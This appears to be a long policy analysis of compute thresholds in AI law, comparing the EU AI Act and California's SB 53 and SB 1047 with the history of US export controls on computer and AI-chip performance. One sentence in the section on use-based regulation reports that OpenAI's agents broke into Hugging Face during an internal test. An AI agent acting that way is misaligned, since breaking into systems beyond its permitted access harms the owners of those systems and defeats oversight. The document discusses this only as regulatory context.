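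Engineers instead count crashes per mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis at Level 4, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars would still be classed as Level 4 if they had crashed more often than people.

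Crash figures are hard to interpret without the automation level, however. Suppose a supervised system would cause ten crashes per million miles by itself, but an attentive driver prevents nine of them, leaving one. A driverless system with two crashes per million miles would look twice as dangerous, although its software was five times safer. A regulator comparing them needs to know whether a person was supposed to be watching, which the level specifies.

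### The case for regulating uses

Defenders of use-based categories can point out that a model's behavior and usefulness also depend on context in hiring and medicine. A model's bias can change with the employer's instructions, and patients may benefit much less from its knowledge than its test results suggest. In these areas, a legal duty is better targeted if it applies to products for a particular use rather than to every model above some level of general ability. A duty tied to a use also gives evaluators a specific question to answer, such as whether a tool that ranks job applicants wrongly rejects more women than men.

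Use-based duties also still apply when the technology changes. The recruitment entry in Annex III covers both small statistical models and large language models. The shift towards reinforcement learning weakened compute thresholds, but this entry did not need rewriting, because ranking applicants affects their prospects in much the same way whichever method is used.

This durability has limits because Annex III is an exhaustive list, so a harmful new use stays outside it until the Commission adds it. For example, companionship is not among the eight areas, even if a chatbot sold for that purpose harms vulnerable users. Intended purpose is also a poor guide to dangers that arise before a product is on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when no provider had offered them to anyone for a listed use.

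## Export controls on computer performance as a precedent

US export law has used measurements of computing power since the early 1990s, long before any AI statute existed. Sellers need a government licence to ship a computer or chip above a set performance limit to certain countries, because this hardware can help design nuclear weapons, break codes and run military operations. Officials have raised the limits many times and replaced the measurement more than once, so the history of these controls is useful evidence on whether legal limits based on technical measurements can keep up with technology.

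### Seven new limits in eight years

Until 2006, the US government rated computers by their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's 1994 rule, *Computers*, sets out the calculation. An exporter worked out how fast each processing element could do arithmetic, adjusted that rate for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for the whole machine, without having to run it. The rule also raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS, after negotiations with Japan.

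From 1996, the limits depended on the destination. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Year | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Same |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Same |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
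| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Same |

These seven revisions raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, or roughly 2.4-fold a year, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

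Officials mostly based the new limits on what they expected manufacturers to be selling soon. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS, for example, was slightly above the 26,000 that industry expected eight-processor computers to reach in early 2001, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). This was sensible because restricting machines that buyers can get anywhere loses US companies sales without protecting anyone. But a limit set this way doesn't reflect how much computing power dangerous uses require. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the often-cited example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about one two-hundredth of the 2002 limit.

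### The waiting period

Congress slowed these changes in November 1997. The law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries in the table's group. If one of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only after reporting to Congress on whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect national security.

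The new level then could not take effect for 180 days, a wait that Congress cut to 60 days in October 2000. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), a change that President Clinton reported on 31 August 2000 took effect on 28 February 2001, and the next, which he reported on 19 January 2001, took effect on 20 March.

The wait applied to the notification level, but the licence limit could change sooner. In late 2000, a company could therefore sell a 25,000-MTOPS computer to a buyer in China without automatically needing a licence, but it still had to notify the government and wait for objections. If the limits had risen steadily by a factor of 2.4 a year, they would have grown by about 50 percent during a six-month wait and 15 percent during a 60-day one. In practice, a new notification level took effect on 14 August 2000, and the President proposed another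 about two weeks later.

The delay gave Congress time to examine each change, but little evidence to base a judgment on. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. The report supporting the 2002 increase predicted that ten companies would soon sell computers near 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten in 2002 and found that only one was making them.

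### A measure that no longer described the machines

Raising the limit could not fix the way MTOPS ranked computers. In 1995, a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export control. By 2000, according to GAO, government experts and industry representatives agreed that it was outdated and invalid. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out the connections between components and the time needed to fetch data from memory. Experts at a 1997 meeting found that the performance of delivered machines could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

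Clusters were an even bigger problem because people had linked ordinary computers, which needed no licence, into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. But a cluster was less useful than a supercomputer with the same rating. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that their capabilities were not comparable. The clusters are therefore good evidence that buyers could get around the limit, but weaker evidence that they had gained everything it was meant to deny them.

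Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect common measure was better than none. A technical committee had examined three alternatives, but none solved the problem of clusters. GAO recommended convening a panel of experts, but the Commerce and Defense Departments declined, saying they were already reviewing the issue. When GAO asked for details of that review, neither department supplied any. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1997 law required him to keep them. In May 2003, the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law.

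### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement came in April 2006, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, called the new measure Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ,

where *R* is the peak rate at which each processor adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more, and *W* is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to long lists of numbers, and 0.3 for others. Exporters express the total in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second, and the limit was 0.75.

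A vector machine that performs one trillion such operations per second scores 0.9 and needs a licence, while an equally fast machine made of ordinary processors scores 0.3 and does not. MTOPS had treated these two kinds of computer too similarly, although vector machines mattered more for national security. It had also counted operations on short numbers, which overstated the scientific performance of cheap processors by up to a factor of two.

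The new formula did not solve the problem of clusters, because it excluded processors linked by local networks. The Bureau chose a threshold of 0.75 partly because China already had powerful clusters of ordinary computers. In effect, the government gave up trying to control such clusters and concentrated on specialised machines.

The change required agreement among four US departments and then among the 40 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Those states agreed in December 2005, more than ten years after the Stanford study. Changing the number was easier under the new measure, too. The limit rose again after Wassenaar meetings in 2013 and 2015, and in 2017 President Trump made the Commerce Secretary responsible for reporting such changes to Congress.

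### AI chips and the 2022 test

APP suited weapons simulation, which needs long, precise numbers, but it was useless for measuring modern AI hardware. Developers train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero, however fast it is.

In October 2022, the Bureau introduced a different test for exports of AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to identify chips suited to large training runs, which divide the work among thousands of processors.

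Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later did much the same with the newer H100, selling the H800 in its place.

### The 2023 correction

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the test. The new rule dropped connection speed and defined total processing performance (TPP) as

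TPP = 2 × M × b,

where *M* is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and *b* is the number of bits in each operation. The 2 is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. The rule added a second quantity,

performance density = TPP / A,

where *A* is the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres, counting only those made with modern, non-planar transistors.

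A chip came under the strictest control if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The A800 can perform 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add steps per second and has an area of 826 square millimetres.

| Test | Calculation for the A800 | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, processing performance | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,800 | Met |
| 2022, connection speed | 400 gigabytes per second | 600 | Not met, so the chip escaped |
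| 2023, TPP | 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,800 | Met, so the chip needed a licence |
| 2023, density | 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.0 | 5.92 | Also met |

Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains that the density condition was meant to stop customers from buying more, smaller chips instead. If Nvidia cut the A800 in half, each half would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density, so it would still need a licence.

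Multiplying by the number of bits also makes TPP harder to distort than the plain count of operations in AI statutes. For example, the A800's TPP is 4,992 whether it is calculated with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

The 2023 rule also created a less strict category. According to Export Compliance Daily, it covered chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under the TPP minimum of the first condition and the density minimum of the second. It could exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, faster than the A100, but the Bureau no longer counted connection speed. This speed and its fast memory made the H20 good at running finished models, although it was much slower than the H100 at training them.

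In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. By July, the administration had promised to grant licences. In January 2026, the Bureau began to review applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This changed how the Bureau reviewed licence applications but kept the same definition of a controlled chip.

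### The withdrawn control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security also tried to extend export controls from chips to the models that companies train on them. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), published a week before President Biden left office, announced controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

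On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with other countries, not to the choice of 10^26 as a measure of capability. A new administration can therefore remove a trigger quickly, but we can't tell from this episode whether the Bureau could have kept this one accurate. Judging by Sam McCandlish's disclosure, the rule would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026.

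### How long the corrections took

| Problem | Time to correct it | What changed | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers reached the limit | Seven changes in about eight years | The number | The President, with reports to Congress from the late 1990s |
| MTOPS ranked computers badly | More than ten years from the 1995 study | The metric | Four departments and the Wassenaar states |
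| The A800 avoided the 2022 test | About a year | The metric | The Bureau |
| The H20 avoided the 2023 test | Over a year from its design becoming public | A licence demand sent to the company | The government, which later relaxed it |

When the rule covered too many computers, the government could fix it by raising the limit, which released computers that had become ordinary. To fix a rule that covered too little, it had to change which quantities it counted. Lowering the MTOPS limit far enough to cover the parts of a cluster would also have covered ordinary office computers, and lowering the 2022 performance limit would not have caught the A800, which already exceeded it.

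How quickly a metric could change depended largely on who had to agree. The 1997 law named composite theoretical performance in its text, and McLoughlin and Fergusson thought that replacing it might need congressional approval. For AI chips, the Bureau could act alone and before public comments closed. According to the National Law Review, the 2023 chip rule was due to take effect on 16 November, a month before the comment deadline. State legislatures that have written 10^26 into a statutory definition cannot change it this quickly.

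### Where the comparison with AI models is weak

Chip performance has an agreed specification. Anyone who knows the A800's peak speed, number format and area can calculate both of its 2023 figures and get the same results, which don't change after the chip is sold. A model's capability score, however, depends on elicitation and can rise after release. A regulator who replaced a compute threshold with a capability test would therefore face disputes about the measurement itself, which the Bureau mostly avoided.

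Even for computers, the agreed measure was theoretical peak performance. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) noted that MTOPS did not measure a machine's actual performance on a particular application. The government still took more than a decade to replace MTOPS, and Nvidia found a way around the first AI chip test within weeks. Model capability has no agreed specification, so a measure of it probably won't last longer without revision.

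The comparison is closer for compute thresholds, because a developer can calculate training compute from a planned design much as a chipmaker calculates TPP. This makes the rule predictable, but it also gives companies an exact figure to stay below. Nvidia set the H20's TPP 32 points under a limit of 2,400, and a developer could similarly plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a threshold of 10^26.

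## Procedures for revising a threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security could rewrite its test for AI chips within a year because it needed no one else's agreement. AI laws give officials less freedom. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, while California's Department of Technology can only send the Legislature a recommendation. A slower procedure lets a threshold drift further before anyone corrects it. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.3 in three months, 1.7 in six months and 3 in a year.

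### The EU's delegated acts

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold of 10^25 operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law under powers the law itself grants. The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant evidence, and also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators.

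Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either institution can block the act within three months, or extend that period by another three, but neither can amend it. Blocking requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so the act takes effect if both do nothing. Once the Commission has a text, it could have a new threshold in force in little more than three months.

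In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Bertuzzi presented the issue as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. The Commission probably had a reason to wait, since its power to fine providers began in August and a new threshold that spring would have changed, at short notice, which providers faced fines.

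That reason no longer applies, but the current text of the Act still contains 10^25. The length of the procedure does not explain this, because the Omnibus, an ordinary amending law that needed the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, entered into force about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025.

Changing the threshold would have milder effects in the EU than in California. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Anthropic would still have to notify the Commission of any that had high-impact capabilities, and the Commission could designate them individually. If the Commission lowered the threshold, providers of weak models could try to rebut the presumption. Either change would require the Commission to assess more models case by case, and it has not yet published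 an example of such an assessment.

The Commission can also change which providers are covered without changing the threshold, by revising its guidelines on which operations count. Suppose a provider uses 9 × 10^24 operations on training and 2 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data. Its model is above the threshold only because the guidelines count the operations used to generate the data. The guidelines are not binding and need no delegated act, so the Commission could drop that rule without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object.

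### California's annual review

SB 53 gives no official the power to change its compute threshold. The section of the law reproduced by the California Department of Technology requires the department to recommend whether and how to update three definitions, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The department must take five things into account:

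- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply;
- how simple it is to decide who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three factors favour a compute threshold over a capability score, which exists only after training and depends on the evaluator's methods. The five factors do not include what models below the threshold can do. The department may still consider this, since the definitions are supposed to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature. If it follows the list closely, though, it will probably recommend another compute figure.

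Commentators have offered the review as a remedy for opposite problems. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects it with the risk that more and more developers will exceed a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise the figure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects it with efficient models that stay below 10^26, which is a reason to lower it. Its example is DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below the threshold even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American ones. One number cannot solve both problems, because if the most capable models are no longer the largest, a figure low enough to include them will also include many ordinary models.

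The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before McCandlish's disclosure about the Claude models. As of August 2026, California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed annual deadlines up to 2039 but no filing.

Even a prompt report would not change the law quickly. California bills usually take effect the following January unless they include an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the Legislature acted on the first report in 2027, the new definition would normally apply from January 2028, 19 months after the last public comments. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 5.7 over those 19 months.

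The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have allowed faster revisions by letting the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Amendments that month also added a $100 million revenue threshold, which the California State Assembly said was meant to avoid burdening small start-ups. By September, legislators had replaced the Attorney General's power with the department's annual report.

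The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists that change among several made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. This exclusion makes the loss of the regulatory power more serious, because no official can now extend the law to an efficient model below the threshold, either by adding that model individually or by changing the definition.

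There were reasonable objections to giving the Attorney General this power. An official who enforces a law may be tempted to widen it, and the Attorney General's office is not a technical body. The Department of Technology is not an obvious choice either, since its usual work includes approving and overseeing the state's own information technology projects.

### The updating clause in SB 1047

According to its text in AGORA, the vetoed SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for original training and for fine-tuning by 1 January 2027, and annually thereafter. This contradicts Arnold and Bernardo (2025), who write in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the bill's final draft had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. That adjustment was separate and applied only to dollar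 amounts.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. Its members were to include experts in AI safety, weapons and the security of critical infrastructure, and none could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it adopted new ones.

The agency could have raised the threshold much more easily than it could have lowered it. It could change the number of operations, but not the separate requirement that a newly trained model's compute cost more than $100 million. At $1.78 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million and a run of 10^25 about $10 million. At that price, lowering the figure to 10^25 would have added almost no models, because nearly all the runs between the two figures would have cost less than $100 million.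 The cost requirement would also have risen each year with inflation, even if computing became cheaper.

The evidence the bill told the agency to consider was one-sided. It included the compute used to train covered models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm, but covered models were by definition already above the thresholds. The agency could have learned about a dangerous model below the thresholds from public comments, but the bill did not tell it to look for one.

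### The November 2026 recommendations

California's executive branch now wants some duties to apply without any compute threshold. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety rules within about two months. The Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to the governor's summary, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment.

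The same announcement describes independent oversight of "powerful AI models" and emergency shutdown authority for "dangerous systems". Rules that apply to all AI companies need no threshold, but someone still has to decide which models are powerful and which systems are dangerous. The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. This definition describes an activity, so it could cover a model of any size.

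A baseline for everyone would not become outdated as training became more efficient, but it could be very broad. Read literally, "all AI companies" includes a three-person firm that fine-tunes a small open model to answer customers' emails. Naming a safety contact would cost such a firm little, but independent testing at every stage might cost more than the product earned. To spare small firms, legislators would have to limit the testing requirement to a narrower group, and they would again need to choose a threshold.

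Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. The Legislature may then have to reconcile two official reports, one proposing standards for every AI company and the other advising how to define the few at the frontier. It may also face resistance from the federal government, as Moses notes that the US Department of Justice has a litigation task force whose targets include California's AI laws.

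### Lowering or raising the figure

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. This would cover its own models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Limiting the change to large developers would also address part of Sacks's objection that a 10^25 threshold would burden small companies.

California could not lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 operations for large frontier developers alone just by changing one number. The law defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the Legislature wrote 10^25 into the definition of a frontier model, smaller developers whose models exceed that figure would also have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. To exempt them, the Legislature would need to set one compute threshold for large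 developers and another for everyone else.

The benefit would also be temporary. If efficiency tripled each year, models with the same abilities would start to fall below the lower threshold after about two years. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was already below that threshold when it came out in January 2025.

Raising the threshold addresses the complaint that ordinary models keep crossing it. But under Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, a tenfold increase in the EU threshold, to 10^26, would exclude only a little over half of the models above 10^25. The excluded models would include any efficient ones with dangerous abilities.

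### An indexed threshold over three years

Legislators could write a yearly change into the law instead of revising the figure by hand. SB 1047 did this for its dollar amounts, which followed California's consumer price index. Training efficiency has no official index, but legislators could assume a threefold gain each year and divide the threshold by three every January, starting from 10^26 in 2027. The costs below use the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia H100 chips and a constant price of $1.78 per chip-hour.

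| January | Threshold (operations) | H100 chip-hours | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 56 million | $100 million |
| 2028 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 19 million | $33 million |
| 2029 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 million | $11 million |
| 2030 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 million | $3.7 million |

By 2030, the law would cover training runs that cost less than $4 million. If the assumption about efficiency is right, this is the correct result for a law meant to limit danger, because the same ability would cost that little to produce. But many more companies would be above the threshold, and duties written for firms with billions of dollars in revenue would be hard to justify for all of them.

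The assumption could easily be wrong, since Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from about 1.8 to 5.3. If the law assumes a gain of 3 and the true gain is *g*, the indexed threshold after three years will be (*g*/3)³ times the compute needed for the original level of ability, and a fixed threshold will be *g*³ times that amount.

| True yearly gain | Fixed threshold after three years | Threshold indexed at 3 |
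|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.8 times too high | 4.6 times too low |
| 3 | 27 times too high | Correct |
| 5.3 | 149 times too high | 5.5 times too high |

The indexed threshold has the smaller proportional error whenever *g* is above the square root of 3, or about 1.7. If the aim is to follow a level of ability, the index is therefore better at nearly any plausible rate of progress. If progress is slow, however, the advantage is small and the error changes direction, so the law covers harmless models instead of missing dangerous ones.

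An indexed law should also apply the threshold for the year in which a model was trained. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in 2027, when the threshold was 10^26, and the threshold falls to 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029. The model, built with 2027 methods, has not become more capable and is still weaker than the models the law was first meant to cover. Applying the 2029 threshold to it would be over-inclusive, and would also unfairly change the rules for a finished product.

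Like a fixed threshold, the index would not correct for unusually large gains from reinforcement learning or inference compute.

### Covering only the leaders

A relative threshold removes the need to estimate efficiency. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest known run, or only the five most capable developers. Such a rule always covers somebody, and legislators never have to update a number. But a developer cannot tell whether it is covered without knowing its competitors' figures, which they often keep secret. It could also become covered because a rival fell behind.

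California's newest bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, takes this approach. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and Attorney General Bonta sponsors it with the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories that are moving fastest, but did not name them.

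The bill would cap the share of computing power that the companies it covers may devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls these restrictions "speed limits". The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Each company would publish monthly reports on its most advanced models, showing how much compute went to safety and to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a wider legislative package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans.

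Ranking laboratories by how fast their models improve can give a different order from ranking them by how capable those models are. In a hypothetical example, one laboratory's best model rises from 150 to 156 on a capability index in a year, while a competitor's rises from 120 to 140. The competitor is still well behind but is improving faster, perhaps because it is learning from the leader's published methods. A law about losing control of self-improving AI should probably cover the leader before the competitor. A ranking by speed would also have to include unreleased models, or a company could appear slow by not releasing its best ones.

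A cap on the share of compute that a company can use for self-improvement has a similar weakness. Under a 10 percent cap, a company with a million chips could use 100,000 of them, while one with 50,000 could use only 5,000. The cap would slow both companies relative to their own plans, but the larger one would still have 20 times as much capacity for the work the bill is meant to restrain. Officials would also need a way to separate self-improvement from ordinary engineering, since a model that writes faster training code contributes to both.

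Quarterly changes may be too frequent for California's usual procedure. The state's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires at least 45 days for public comment on a regulation, and the Office of Administrative Law then has 30 working days, or about six weeks, to review it. Together these steps can take almost a quarter, not counting time to gather evidence or answer comments. The bill would need to exempt the adjustments from that procedure or set a formula for them.

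### Naming an updater and limiting its power

Arnold and Bernardo, who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names, say that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They expect objections from companies that fear sudden changes and from legislators who fear that an agency will stretch the law, and they worry that state agencies may lack the necessary staff and knowledge. To address these concerns, they propose naming a competent updater, giving it access to experts, specifying the evidence it must consider, and holding reviews at predictable intervals. They also want the updater to be allowed to act between reviews when necessary.

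SB 53 follows much of this advice. It names a department, sets annual deadlines, lists factors, calls for public input and states a purpose for each definition. But the Legislature did not give the department the power to change the law, and most of these safeguards are meant to stop an agency from misusing that power.

A purpose clause is the most useful of Arnold and Bernardo's proposals for controlling drift. Under their example clause, an agency could extend a law to a model only if the model was among the most advanced so far in some domain or made a specified harm considerably more likely. The harm condition would let the agency cover dangerous models that are not at the frontier, such as a small biological model or a distilled one. SB 53's purposes refer only to the frontier and to developers' resources, so the Department of Technology has less reason to recommend covering such models.

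Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exemptions, such as for a model that has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use. This would reduce over-inclusion without raising the threshold for every model. But a few months without incident is weak evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year would get through six months without one about 99.5 percent of the time. Such an exemption should therefore depend on tests as well as on the model's record.

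None of these measures forces a decision. An expiry date could, because the threshold would lapse after perhaps two years unless legislators renewed it. But a deadlocked legislature could let the whole law lapse. Specifying a replacement in advance would be safer, so that a threshold of 10^26 fell to 10^25 unless the legislature voted for something else. Developers who now benefit from delay would then have a reason to want the review finished on time.

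### Adaptability and the limits on delegation

Constitutional law limits how much of this work legislators can delegate to officials. In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. Changing the compute threshold falls within that limit, and Article 51(3) of the AI Act expressly provides for it. Replacing the concept of high-impact capabilities would be much harder to defend, because that concept determines which models the systemic-risk rules cover.

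In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court set in 1928. The Court has rarely struck down a law for failing it, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a broad power to set the contributions that telecommunications companies pay into a subsidy fund. The FRONTIER Act's adjustable threshold would therefore probably survive if Congress clearly stated what the threshold was for. An agency that tried to update a fixed figure by reinterpreting the statute would have a weaker case. After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because a statute is ambiguous.

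The California Supreme Court upheld something close to an index in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), which concerned a proposed ordinance tying firefighters' pay in Alhambra to average pay in the city and county of Los Angeles. Alhambra's voters would have made the basic policy choice, and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay. By analogy, the Legislature could probably tie a compute threshold to an outside measure of efficiency. The legal argument would be weaker if the measure came from an AI developer that could change its own legal duties by publishing a new estimate.

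Within these limits, updating could still be much faster than California now allows. The stronger objection to faster updating is that companies need to know the rules before they commit money to a training run. A legislature could address this by applying the threshold in force on the day training starts and requiring six months' notice of any change. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 1.7 during the notice period. That is a modest drift to accept for predictability, compared with the factor of 5.7 under California's likely timetable.

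Easier revision would also make it less risky to legislate early, because a mistaken threshold does less harm if an agency can correct it in months. Ziosi and colleagues write that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. They expect California's first choices, including which companies to cover, to shape how the state manages risk for years.

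An agency with the power to revise a threshold may not use it. In April 2026 the European Commission still would not commit to an update, although it had a workable procedure and outside support for one. A legislature that lets an agency set the threshold should also require the agency to decide by a fixed date whether to change it, and to publish its reasons either way.

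## Triggers based on evaluations or on the developer

A compute threshold still measures operations, even if a legislature revises it every year. Other proposals would replace that measure with a model's test results, the danger levels in a company's own safety framework, or the amount a company earns or spends. A good replacement should let developers know before training whether the law will apply, and let outsiders check the answer. It should also be hard to game and still work after evaluators change their tests.

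### A score on a composite index

In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published six outside studies on classifying models. The European Commission (2025) expected them to inform its work under the AI Act. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* addresses the related question of whether a model is general-purpose. It scores the model in four areas of cognition, including quantitative and logical reasoning, and combines the scores into one measure of generality. A regulator could use this measure instead of the indicator of 10^23 operations.

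For the most capable models, Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed comparing a model's weighted benchmark score with that of a reference model. They specify that the model sees no worked examples, reasons before it answers, and takes most of the benchmarks three times in full. These conditions may not bring out the model's best performance, but the score only has to allow a fair comparison between models.

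Providers can test their own models this way only if the questions are public, but developers can train on public questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid such training, and suggest that regulators could also keep some questions hidden. But if hidden questions decided the result, a provider could not work out its legal status without asking the regulator.

The weights are also open to dispute. The study offers a simpler version in which the four benchmarks count almost equally, and choosing it could reverse a result. Take a model that scores 10 percentage points above the reference model on GPQA Diamond, 12 points below it on HumanEval, and the same on the other two. With the main weights, it finishes ahead of the reference:

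3.27 × 0.10 − 1.98 × 0.12 ≈ +0.09.

With equal weights of 0.25, it finishes behind:

0.25 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.12 = −0.005.

The index's main weights come from a table of existing models, so they can shift whenever the regulator adds a model to the table. A law based on an index would need to fix the weights for a set period. Otherwise, a model could change category because other companies had released new models.

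Another of the six studies, the Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that combines capability tests with safety benchmarks. The effect depends on whether a model must meet both conditions or only one. A law that covered only models that were both capable and unsafe might include Claude Mythos but leave out Claude Fable, the same model with stronger protections. But a thief who stole Fable's weights might be able to remove those protections. If either condition were enough, the law would also cover weak models with poor safeguards.

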